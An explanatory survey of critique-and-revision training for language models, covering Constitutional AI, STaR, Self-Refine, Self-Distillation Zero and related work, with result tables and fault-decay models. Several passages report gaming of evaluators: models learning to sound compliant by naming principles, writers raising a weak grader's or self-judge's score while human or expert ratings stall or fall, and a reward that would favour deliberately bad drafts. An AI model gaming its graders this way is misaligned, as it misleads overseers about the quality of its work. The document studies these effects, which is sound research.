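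A likely reason is that the revision request already specifies what to remove, namely anything harmful, unethical or illegal. A capable model can apply that to a guide to shoplifting without a critique, while a small model may need the critique to see which sentences the instruction applies to. The result may therefore not extend to tasks where problems are harder to find. If an answer contains a subtle factual error, an instruction to remove errors does not help a model that can't find it, and an inaccurate critique could lead the model to change something that was right.

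The wording of the requests probably encouraged the overstatement. Several presuppose a fault, such as the one to "identify specific ways" in which the answer is harmful, and one calls for the strongest argument that it was harmful. GPT-4 behaved similarly when it simulated the user in the PRELUDE experiments.

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Their comparison weakens this argument for large models. If revisions are nearly the same without a critique, and the critique is often wrong, then the critique doesn't reliably explain why the model changed its answer.

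### How the trained model compared

Bai and colleagues compared trained models by having crowdworkers converse with two models at a time and choose the better reply at each turn. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models, then converted them into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

The model trained on revisions was more harmless than the helpful-only assistant, but less harmless than the assistant Anthropic had trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than both assistants. It was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model it started from.

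This comparison doesn't show that model-written revisions are worse training material than human labels, because the models were also trained by different methods. Both assistants had gone through reinforcement learning, whereas the revision-trained model had only imitated targets. The workers also had instructions to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. That probably lowered the score of the assistant trained with human harmlessness labels, which still scored higher than the revision-trained model.

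After the first phase, the revision-trained model was still less harmless than one of the two assistants trained on human feedback. In the second phase, it wrote two answers to each red-team prompt, and another model chose the better one under a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting model was significantly more harmless than the revision-trained model and both assistants.

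### A starting point for reinforcement learning

Bai and colleagues intended the revision-trained model as a starting point for reinforcement learning. They describe the main purpose of the supervised phase as changing the distribution of the model's responses "easily and flexibly", so that reinforcement learning takes less time and needs less exploration, which means trying out answers that the model currently gives rarely.

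A preference model scores every answer, so the model being trained could in principle improve by small steps, as one of the film-line models did with a graded reward. But if nearly all of its samples explain how to hack the wifi, the reward mostly separates worse instructions from better-hedged ones. The AI-made labels have the same limitation, because the judging model must choose between two answers even if both are bad. In one worked example from that phase, both answers give dangerous information about drugging people, and the judging model picks one because it mentions that the practice is illegal. After training on revisions, a pair is much more likely to contain an answer that declines and explains why, so the preference model can learn from examples of what developers want.

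The revision-trained model wrote the response pairs used to train the preference model and was also the starting point for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspected that this would help because, at least early in reinforcement learning, the preference model would score the kind of text it had learned from.

*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* gives good reasons for the supervised phase but does not measure how much exploration it saved. That would require running the same reinforcement learning from a model not trained on revisions, which the paper does not report. The assistants trained on human feedback did start from pretrained models, but their rewards also differed, so comparing against them does not isolate the effect of the supervised phase.

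### How improbable the revisions were

The account of exploration assumes that the revised answers were uncommon before training, but Bai and colleagues don't report how likely those answers were under either the helpful-only assistant that wrote the drafts or the pretrained model that was trained on the revisions. They report preference-model scores and crowdworkers' choices, which measure how good an answer is.

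"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes the first drafts as typically quite harmful. That description is consistent with a harmless answer in one draft out of five or in one out of a million.

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how the loop performs on newer models. It reran the four rounds from 2022 on 1,000 adversarial prompts, with the original worked examples but no training afterwards. It compared this with its own single-round method, in which the model criticises its draft using relevant articles of the French penal code. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

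| Model | First drafts | After four rounds with the 2022 principles | After one round with penal code articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

The share of acceptable drafts, Z in the yield formula, ranges here from 0.19 for Mistral to 0.43 for Qwen. If revision never made an acceptable draft unacceptable, the share of unacceptable drafts repaired over the four rounds, r, was 0.77 for Gemini, 0.63 for Mistral and 0.74 for Qwen. Revision clearly raised the yield. But even with a Z of 0.19, a developer who sampled repeatedly and kept the harmless answers would need only about five attempts per success if all prompts were equally hard. Because prompts vary in difficulty, some could take far more.

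The helpful-only assistant of 2022 had not been trained to avoid harm, so its Z was presumably lower than Gemini's. Even so, declining to help with a crime is not especially unusual for a language model, and enough sampling may have found some of the targets in Constitutional AI.

The numbers also depend on the judge. Delage and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second judge, and it classified 42.8% of Mistral's answers as still harmful after the four rounds, while GPT-5 classified 29.5% as harmful.

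### Where later pipelines get their principles

When Constitutional AI was developed, a 52-billion-parameter model needed worked examples to avoid confusing critiques with revisions. Researchers have since kept the basic loop and changed other parts of the method, starting with the choice of principles.

Delage and colleagues chose principles based on the prompt instead of drawing them at random. A classifier first assigns the prompt to one of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination, and the model then sees the articles that the researchers selected for that theme. Because the model sees all the relevant rules from the start, one round is enough, and it took less than half as long as four rounds with random principles. It also left fewer harmful answers with all three models. The legal articles may not explain all of this improvement, because the revision instruction is also much stricter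 than those of 2022. It rules out anything that could encourage harm, even indirectly or in fiction, and calls for a kind and educational tone. A fair test would combine that instruction with the old principles.

A stronger model can also write the principles. In *ITERALIGN*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave red-team prompts to open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and had GPT-3.5 flag the bad answers. GPT-4 then wrote principles to address the faults that the flagged answers shared. The open model revised its own answers, applying the principles one at a time in random order, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revised answers. They repeated the cycle with the fine-tuned model, so that each new set of principles addressed the faults that remained.

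Chen and colleagues made two other changes. They revised only flagged answers, which protects good drafts from needless rewriting. They also had the model in training draft and revise its own answers, whereas in 2022 a tuned assistant had written the targets for a pretrained model. Harmlessness on one benchmark improved by up to 13.5%, the best result among several models and datasets. Their evaluator also checked the revised answers and found none that were still bad. Revision may have always worked, or the evaluator may have been too lenient.

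Principles can also come from the public. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Schertel and colleagues (2026) drew up a constitution from people's statements about how AI should behave and their reasons for preferring one answer to another. They compared it with a constitution inferred from preferences alone, which consists mostly of advice on style, such as answering directly and using clear paragraphs. For each constitution, they ran a small version of the 2022 method. They had Mistral-Instruct draft answers to 2,000 red-team prompts, criticise each answer using one randomly chosen principle and revise it once. They then fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on the revisions and trained it further with DPO, using another model's choices between pairs of answers.

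The two models did about equally well on a test of general knowledge but differed widely on 100 new red-team prompts. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model with the broader constitution and in 37% from the one with the style constitution, even though both constitutions were used with a revision template that told the reviser to refuse unsafe requests. Bai and colleagues had found that the number of principles made no difference to the score, but all of their principles were about harm. The subject of the principles evidently does matter, but the principles also guided the choices for DPO, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the revisions.

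### Principles in view before the draft

In the 2022 method, the model saw a principle only after finishing its draft. *Reflect*, by Bell, Zhang and colleagues at Duke University (2026), instead puts all the principles into the prompt before the model begins to write. The model then rates its draft on each principle from 1 to 5, and critiques and revises it only if at least one rating is below 3. The model therefore decides whether the draft needs changing, a step the 2022 method left out.

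The experiment used principles chosen because models do not normally follow them, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. This makes it a better test of improbable targets than an experiment on declining to help with a crime. The larger GPT-4.1 graded GPT-4.1 mini's answers for conformance to the principles. With no principles in its prompt, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1.68 out of 5. Fine-tuning on 1,664 revised answers raised this to 4.60, still with no principles in the prompt.

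Most of that distance came from drafting with the principles in view, not from revision. In the group's main tests of the same constitution, such drafts by GPT-4.1 mini already averaged 4.55, and revision added only 0.10. The training was therefore largely context distillation, with the principles as the prompt that is later removed. Revision was more useful for removing the remaining failures, cutting the share of principle ratings that counted as violations from 7.7% to 3.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the same principles much less well when drafting, and revision lowered its share of violations from 47.3% to 13.3%.

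The researchers also trained a copy of GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on pairs of drafts and revisions, which raised its score only from 1.68 to 1.70. When both texts in a pair follow the principles, the difference between them contains little information about the principles. The DPO run also used a much lower learning-rate setting and fewer passes through the data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two methods in general.

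When Bell and colleagues put the fine-tuned models back into the draft-and-revise procedure, the results could be worse than with the original model. They suggest that the models had learned to sound compliant, for instance by mentioning principles by name, and that such drafts passed the self-rating without following the principles.

### Training on the whole process

Bai and colleagues left the draft and the critique out of the training target, but *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on the whole sequence. The trained model reads a set of principles, writes a draft, decides whether to keep or revise it, and if necessary writes a critique and a final answer, all in one generation. The aim is a model that can follow principles it did not see in training, whereas the 2022 method builds a fixed set into the weights.

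They first fine-tune the model on sequences that combine its own drafts with decisions, critiques and revisions by GPT-4.1. Then they use reinforcement learning, with a judge that rewards the model when its revision is better than its draft. With that reward alone, the model could most easily score well by writing a bad draft and then improving it. The judge therefore also compares each draft with one from the model before training, and penalises the model if the new draft is worse.

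Much as in the 2022 work on Constitutional AI, fine-tuning produced part of the improvement and reinforcement learning added more. For Tulu 3 8B, one of five models in the study, a judge preferred the model's answers after fine-tuning alone to the original model's in 78% of comparisons, with the same principles in both prompts. This rose to 95% after reinforcement learning.

The group also reran the 2022 method, including its reinforcement learning, on the small open model Olmo-3-7B. On principles that neither model had seen in training, the judge preferred the new method's answers in about 77% of comparisons, whether or not the older method's prompt included the principles. On financial questions, including them narrowed the gap, and the judge preferred the new method's answers in 59% of comparisons.

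Critique and revision make the output longer. Averaged over the five models, a plain answer took 238 tokens, while the draft, critique and final answer together took 1,424. A developer who trains only on the final revision needs to generate the critique just once, when making the data. A model that learns the whole process generates a critique nearly every time it revises an answer, and on the group's test prompts these models revised more than 90% of their drafts.

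## Revision guided by feedback, a known answer or a test result

To fix what the drafter could not get right, a reviser needs more information, more computation or an easier task. In the clock-reading task, almost no repairs succeeded unless the reviser had the correct time.

More computation can mean reasoning for longer, or generating several candidate revisions and using a scorer to pick one. It can also mean making a second attempt, which sometimes succeeds by luck where the first failed. A task is also easier when someone has already done part of it. For example, cutting a sentence that a reader has complained about takes less skill than writing the whole text without that fault.

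Extra information usually makes the largest difference. Developers get it from five main sources.

| Source of help | What the reviser receives | What it must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Human comment | A description of a fault, sometimes with a remedy | How to change the text |
| Correct answer | The end point | The reasoning that leads there |
| Reference solution | One complete good answer | How to adapt it, and why each step holds |
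| Pass/fail signal | Whether the draft is acceptable | Where the fault is and what should replace it |
| Stronger model | A critique, a rewritten answer or both | Little, if the stronger model does the rewriting |

Feedback, known answers and test results differ greatly in how much information they carry. A pass/fail signal carries at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. If one draft in a thousand is acceptable, failure is almost certain and the signal carries about 0.01 bits on average. A bare "fail" is therefore least informative for the most improbable targets. Naming the correct option among five equally likely ones carries 2.3 bits, and a written comment or a reference solution can carry far more.

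### Human comments

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) built training targets from human comments, eight months before Constitutional AI appeared. A model writes a draft, and a person comments on it. The model then uses the input, the draft and the comment to write several revisions, which the paper calls refinements. A scorer picks one, and the researchers fine-tune a model to produce it from the input alone.

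A model must be capable enough to use the feedback it gets, so the first experiment tested whether models could follow a comment at all. Each test sentence contained up to ten offensive words, and the instruction named up to three to remove. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters returned exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, while a version with about 6.7 billion did so 8.7% of the time.

In the main experiment, the researchers wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts drafted by InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT then wrote 20 refinements of each draft. Software converted the texts into vectors and picked the refinement closest to the comment, since comments often describe what a better summary would contain. After fine-tuning on the chosen refinements, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' own in 51% of comparisons,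 compared with 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points because there were only 100 test posts.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with up to 5,000 comments. Hired annotators described the most important shortcoming of each draft and wrote their own ideal summary. The model then wrote five refinements per draft. The researchers asked a language model whether each refinement incorporated the comment, using five wordings of the question, and kept the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes".

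Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the annotators' in 31.3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on the annotators' summaries gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on unrevised drafts gave 27.3%. These win rates are lower than in 2022 partly because the annotators' summaries were a higher standard. Evaluators preferred them to the Reddit originals 72% of the time.

Surprisingly, refinements worked better as training targets than human summaries, even though evaluators considered the human summaries better. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements were easier to learn because GPT-3 gave them higher probability before training. The lead of 2.4 points is only about one standard error, although refinements led at all three training set sizes. Training on refinements also moved GPT-3 further from its original distribution than training on human summaries did, which the researchers had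 not expected.

Their evaluation of the refinements separates the effect of the comment from the effect of trying again without it. In the table, the middle column shows how often evaluators preferred the text to the draft, and the last column shows how often the text addressed the comment's main point.

| Text | Preferred to the draft | Main point addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement without a comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
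| Refinement with a comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five refinements with a comment | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Much of the general improvement came from asking the model to try again. The comment mattered more for fixing the particular fault the annotator had named. But even the selected refinements failed to fix that fault in over 40% of cases, and the method always keeps one of the five refinements, so many training targets still contained it.

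The selection step was weak too. Choosing the refinement most similar to the comment, as in the 2022 method, now did no better than choosing at random. The language model's choice beat a random one in 56% of comparisons, but the longest refinement did so in 65%.

Scheurer and colleagues justify their algorithm as a form of importance sampling. Ideally, they would train on a distribution p\* that gives an answer y a probability proportional to exp(βs(y)), where s is its quality and β controls how strongly the distribution favours the best answers. They cannot sample from p\*, so they instead sample refinements from the distribution ρ introduced earlier, with the comment included in the reviser's input.

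Weighting each refinement by p\*(y)/ρ(y) would correct for the difference between the two distributions. Computing ρ(y) would require a sum over every possible draft and comment, so the researchers treat it as constant. They also let β grow without limit, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring refinement. The method then reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the best of the five refinements. Dividing by ρ(y) would have reduced the weight of phrases that the reviser overuses, so treating it as constant lets the reviser's habits pass into the targets.

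Comments also worked well alongside ordinary preference data. Scheurer and colleagues trained a separate model on pairwise comparisons of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned GPT-3. Evaluators preferred the selected summaries to the annotators' in 50.8% of comparisons, but each one required 64 generations.

### Known answers

Question sets with answers are common, but worked reasoning costs much more to collect. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used known answers to obtain reasoning that a model had failed to find on its own.

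STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) prompts a model with a few worked examples so that it writes a rationale, or chain of reasoning, before its answer. STaR keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer, fine-tunes the original model on them and uses the fine-tuned model to generate the next batch. This loop eventually stalls because questions the model gets wrong contribute no training data.

Zelikman and colleagues therefore add a step called rationalisation. For each question the model failed, they mark the correct answer in the prompt and ask the model for a new rationale. In one of their worked examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct among five options. The rationale is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout, and that a cart fits best. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer,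 the researchers add it to the training data with the hint removed from the prompt.

Here the failed draft only determines which questions get a hint. The model doesn't see the draft, so this is not strictly revision. The yield formula still applies, with r as the chance that a hinted attempt passes the filter.

The researchers tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 72.5% with STaR, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. A fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. The arithmetic results are more relevant to improbable targets, because GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time even with worked examples in its prompt. After 16 rounds of STaR, it scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, and rationalisation sped up early progress.

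A model can write a plausible argument for a conclusion it has no way to reach. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues filter out rationales that lead to wrong answers, assuming they are worse than those that lead to correct ones. That is reasonable when the model works without a hint, though a blind guess among five options still passes 20% of the time. When the prompt includes the hint, the model can pass by copying it, so the filter is weakest for the rationales that most need checking. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with a high chance of a lucky guess produce many poor rationales, and they call filtering these out an open problem.

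Training only for correct answers may also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, notes that this often happens.

### Reasoning fitted to the answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly seeing the answer shapes the reviser's reasoning. The reviser sees both the question Q and the answer A when it writes the reasoning R, so the training text follows P(R | Q, A). The trained model sees only Q and has to produce reasoning from P(R | Q).

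Peng and colleagues use three measures of this difference. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, leaving out words already in the question. Probabilistic anchoring is the fraction of the model's uncertainty about the answer that disappears once it reads the reasoning. Trajectory anchoring measures how much the visible answer guides the writing, token by token:

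average over tokens of [H(next token | Q, text so far) − H(next token | Q, A, text so far)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the model splits its probability equally among four words without the answer but between only two with it, the difference at that token is one bit.

Peng and colleagues took 10,000 queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and paired each with a polished response. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, then wrote reasoning leading to each response. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end lowered lexical anchoring but raised trajectory anchoring, and models trained on that reasoning performed worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of something keep thinking of it. The measurements fit this explanation, but the comparison with human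 psychology is only an analogy.

In their alternative, the model first writes an outline, then writes the full reasoning from it. Each step in the outline has a label, such as "planning" or "inference", and a short description without specific values, such as "calculate the ratio". This lowered all three measures, even though the model could see the answer throughout. A version that trained models to write both the outline and the reasoning scored up to 10 points higher than instructing the model to hide the answer.

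A developer wants the known answer to steer the model towards the right approach, while every step still follows from the question. Low anchoring alone doesn't achieve this. If the answer had no influence, the model would write what it writes unaided, which usually leads to the wrong result on a question it has already failed. Checking the final answer can't establish that every step follows from the question.

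STaR removes the hint from its training prompts, so the model cannot learn to rely on being given the answer, but the hint's influence on the rationale remains. By contrast, *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) deliberately trained a model to reason backwards by leaving the correct answer in every training prompt and asking for plausible reasoning to support it.

### Pass/fail signals and Self-Distillation Zero

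In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used one model to both draft and revise, and told the reviser only whether the draft's final answer was correct. They appended a control phrase to each draft, "Let me rephrase the above solution" if the answer was correct and "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over" if it was not, and the model continued from there.

To make the training data, the model answered 10,000 competition mathematics problems once each and got about half right. It then wrote three revisions of every draft. The researchers discarded revisions with a wrong final answer and ended up with 6,000 traces, each consisting of a question, a draft, a control phrase and a correct revision. They repeated the procedure separately for programming problems. The traces include rephrasings of correct drafts as well as repairs of wrong ones.

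The first training phase uses each trace twice and adds the two losses together:

- revision loss = −log P(revision | question, draft, control phrase)
- generation loss = −log P(draft, control phrase, revision | question)

The revision loss trains the model to improve a draft it is given. The generation loss trains it to write the whole sequence from the question alone, including the wrong draft. The model therefore learns to make an attempt, notice a mistake and start again in one answer. This improves accuracy but makes answers longer. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average first answer grew from 3,708 to 8,458 tokens.

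The second phase moves the benefit of revision into the first attempt. It uses 9,000 new questions and one draft for each. A frozen copy of the model from the first phase acts as the reviser and sees the question x, the complete draft y and the control phrase c. For every position in the draft, it computes the probabilities of the next token as if it had begun its revision with the same words. Training then brings the drafter's probabilities closer to the reviser's by minimising

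Σ KL(drafter(· | x, h) ‖ reviser(· | x, y, c, h)), summed over the tokens of y,

where h is the part of the draft before the current token and KL measures the difference between two distributions. The reviser doesn't write a revision in this phase. Its probabilities serve as the target, so even a failed draft gives a training signal at every token. Average answer length on AIME 2024 fell to 3,518 tokens, and accuracy rose further.

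He and colleagues compared SD-Zero with other methods on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on its own correct answers. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 54.3 | 46.7 |
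| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| SD-Zero, first phase only | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| SD-Zero, both phases | 60.3 | 51.5 |

All methods used the same 15,000 questions per subject, and the three that sample from the model generated similar numbers of tokens. GRPO made only one pass through the questions, with four answers to each, and longer training might have helped it. But doubling the number of answers raised its average on the mathematics benchmarks from 51.7% to just 52.3%, against 57.3% for SD-Zero. GRPO did better on new problems from the same collection as the training questions, scoring 62.9% with Qwen against SD-Zero's 60.4%, but SD-Zero did better on other competitions and on programming.

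### Learning to revise

Qwen3-4B-Instruct could not revise its answers well before training. He et al. had it make about 1,000 attempts at the AIME 2024 problems and then revise each answer, knowing whether it was correct. Revision raised the untrained model's accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 59.6% to 60.7%. After the first training phase, revision raised accuracy by 5.0 points, from 66.7% to 71.7%. The net gain rose from 2.7% to 15.0% of the initially wrong answers.

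The untrained model would have done better to discard a failed draft and start again. It solved 76.7% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, 17.1 points above its average accuracy. Each extra attempt adds no more than the one before it, so the second attempt must add at least a seventh of that, or 2.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for revision. This comparison is slightly unfair to revision, because the 1.1 points are what remains after subtracting any correct answers that the model spoiled by rephrasing them. Having the failed draft in the prompt may have drawn the model back to the same approach.

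He and colleagues conclude that the trained model learned to correct its answers and was not just sampling again. By the same calculation, a fresh attempt by that model would gain at least 2.9 points, and possibly more than 5.0. To support their conclusion, they would need a direct comparison with a second independent attempt.

The second phase depended on training the reviser first. When the researchers applied the second phase directly to the original model, average accuracy on the eight benchmarks rose only from 49.8% to 51.4%, and revision didn't improve. Once trained, the reviser disagreed with a wrong draft mostly on a small share of the tokens. In one case, it lowered the probability of a faulty symmetry argument and raised that of a correct solution using coordinates.

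A single bit cannot specify where an error is, so the model must already have had some ability to find it, and the signal prompted it to use that ability. SD-Zero also worked under favourable conditions, since about half the drafts were correct and the signal therefore carried nearly a full bit. These results don't show that a bare "fail" would help with answers the model almost never produces.

Some tests give more detail, such as an error message or the test case that a program got wrong. In *REVES*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to use such feedback. They let a model revise repeatedly, kept the sequences that ended in success and turned every wrong answer along the way into a separate revision exercise for reinforcement learning. When test cases were available during use, their models scored 6.5 points higher on a programming benchmark than models trained only to answer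 in one attempt. They also trained the models to judge whether an answer is correct, so the models can decide when to stop revising if no test is available.

### Reference solutions and stronger models

A model may not benefit much more from a reference solution than from a final answer, even though the solution contains much more information. He and colleagues tested an earlier form of self-distillation in which the teacher is the same model with a reference solution in its prompt. Replacing the solution with the final answer lowered average accuracy on mathematics by less than a point. They describe the answer-only version as much worse, but their figures do not support this. Both versions barely improved on the original model.

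Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, also helped little. Its average score rose by 0.2 points and its scores on some benchmarks fell, so a correct solution is not always a good target for the model being trained.

He and colleagues compared sources of training data on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.0% of the puzzles before training. Fine-tuning on correct answers from GPT-4o raised this to 61.7%, and fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 60.5%. Fine-tuning on Qwen's own correct first attempts gave 55.2%, while its own correct revisions gave 63.0%. Its correct revisions were therefore about as useful as correct answers from much stronger models. When incorrect revisions were included, the result fell to 52.9%, below that from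 its correct first attempts.

A stronger model can also teach smaller models to revise. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to classify the errors in a text by type, then write a critique and a corrected version. It trained smaller models to write the critiques and corrections themselves. These models don't need GPT-4 for each new draft, but they can learn only from errors that GPT-4 identified.

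### Values, tone and honesty

Many qualities that developers want in an assistant, such as kindness in a letter of condolence, cannot be checked against a known answer or by running a test.

Human comments work well for revising tone. A reader can say that a letter sounds cold, or that its second paragraph is about the writer, even if she couldn't write a better letter herself. She can also explain which of two conflicting values should take priority in a difficult case. But she can only comment on what she notices, and she needs to know the facts to object to a fluent false statement.

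Known answers can help make revised targets factually accurate, but training on those targets may also teach a model to make claims it has no basis for. Suppose a model doesn't know when a minor poet was born, and the reviser receives the date as a hint. Once the developer removes the hint, the target confidently states a date the starting model didn't know. Training may teach the model that date, but it may also teach it to state other dates it doesn't know. The honest target might have been "I don't know". With a mathematics problem, the model can at least check the steps that lead to the answer.

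A reference response to a moral question shows one acceptable position and one way of expressing it, but not which other positions would be acceptable. A model can also justify the response with reasons that played no part in choosing it. Peng and colleagues' experiment is relevant because their reviser worked backwards from whole responses to users' queries.

Developers need a person or a model to judge whether an answer passes or fails on values or tone. They can use the verdict to discard bad revisions, but a "fail" doesn't show the reviser whether the answer was too blunt or too preachy. He et al. tested SD-Zero only on tasks with checkable answers and left other tasks as an open problem.

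A stronger model can supply many comments, reference responses and verdicts, but its preferences then become the standard. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used Claude Opus models in place of human experts to judge short stories by Qwen3-8B and plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. They used the written judgements to train a weaker grader rather than to guide revisions, and the grader then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

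Without this training, the weaker grader worked only briefly before the writing model learned to raise the grader's score while the expert's score fell. Regular fine-tuning on new expert judgements made the grader more reliable. For the stories, this produced about 80% of the improvement possible with direct expert scoring, using up to 20 times fewer expert judgements. Graders trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed sooner than those trained on its full written reasoning. But Claude Opus also scored the final stories, so it is unknown whether human readers would have preferred them.

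## What repeated rounds of revision add

Developers can have the same answer revised several times before training on it, as Bai and colleagues did with four rounds per draft. Or they can train a model on revised answers, have the trained model draft and revise again, and train on the new revisions, as Chen and colleagues did in ITERALIGN. Both methods change the text, but the second also changes the model that writes the drafts and, if one model does every job, judges and revises them.

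### Revising one answer several times

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested repeated revision on seven tasks. A single model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds and with no training. Examples in the prompt show the model how to write specific comments that include a fix. For instance, if a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the comment is that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better.

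The table shows scores by round on three of the tasks, averaged over GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sentiment reversal means rewriting a text to express the opposite opinion. In constrained generation, the model writes a sentence that must include 20 to 30 given concepts.

| Task | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
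| Constrained generation | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

The scores rose in every round, as the harmlessness scores did in Constitutional AI. The first round produced about three-quarters of the total gain for code and just over half for constrained generation, but only a third for sentiment reversal.

Math scores hardly improved. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its solutions was that everything looked good, and further rounds can't help when the feedback identifies no errors. When the models received outside feedback on whether an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

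Later versions were not always better. When a model invented acronyms, a round of revision could improve one quality and worsen another, so Madaan and colleagues had the model score each version on several qualities and used the scores to choose the output. For the same reason, a developer who makes training targets this way should keep every version.

### Faults that survive every round

A simple model shows why the gains shrink. Suppose that a share b of a draft's faults is invisible to the reviser, and that the reviser fixes each visible fault with probability d in every round. The share of faults left after k rounds is

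b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ᵏ.

With b = 0.2 and d = 0.6, the share of faults left is 0.52 after one round, 0.33 after two and 0.22 after four. It never falls below 0.2, and after four rounds about nine in ten of the remaining faults are invisible ones. The first round removes 48% of the original faults, while the third and fourth together remove only 11% and use twice the compute.

A reviser with a higher d reaches the floor sooner but doesn't lower it. To lower b, a developer has to change what the reviewer can see, for example by giving it a test result, a known answer or a comment from someone else.

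The constrained-generation scores fit this pattern. If each point short of 100 counts as a fault, faults fell from 71.0 to 59.7, 53.3 and then 50.3. Setting b = 0.65 and d = 0.46 reproduces the three later values to within 0.3 points. With those settings, the score would level off at about 54. Fitting two unknowns to three numbers is a weak test, though. A missing concept is also easy to see, so b here must include faults that the models could have noticed but failed to fix.

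Later rounds remove fewer faults than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that all visible faults are equally easy to fix and that each round is an independent chance to fix them. In practice, a reviser fixes the easy faults first, and if it has missed a fault once, it will probably miss it again.

This calculation also leaves out faults that the reviser adds. Suppose each round adds new faults equal to 5% of the original number, and a fifth of these are invisible. With the same b and d as before, the total falls to 32% of the original number after five rounds, then climbs to 37% after ten because the invisible faults accumulate. The total is therefore lowest after a certain number of rounds, but the reviser can't tell when it has passed that point.

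A reliable test solves part of this problem because the procedure can stop at the first correct answer instead of revising it further. In *REVES*, Liu and colleagues train models to revise with test feedback and write the chance of success as a sum over attempts. Each term is the chance that the procedure reaches that attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt then succeeds. The chance that an attempt succeeds usually falls from one attempt to the next, since the problems still unsolved tend to be the hard ones.

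### Rising scores without better essays

Many tasks have no such test, so developers use a model's score to decide whether a revision is an improvement. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared such scores with human ratings, starting with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10 using a written rubric, and the author then rewrote it. The researchers varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds, which produced 92 sequences of six essays per model.

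Twenty-three hired raters, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, then scored the essays using the same rubric. Three raters scored each essay, and none saw two essays from the same sequence, so they couldn't reward an essay just for having followed earlier advice.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the human ratings, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. The human raters saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Their ratings of the other qualities, such as depth and style, levelled off after one round or declined in the last few.

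GPT-4 also gave higher scores than people did, but the human ratings rose in the later rounds, so the extra revisions had some value. It is unclear how far this would hold for current models, which are much stronger than these two.

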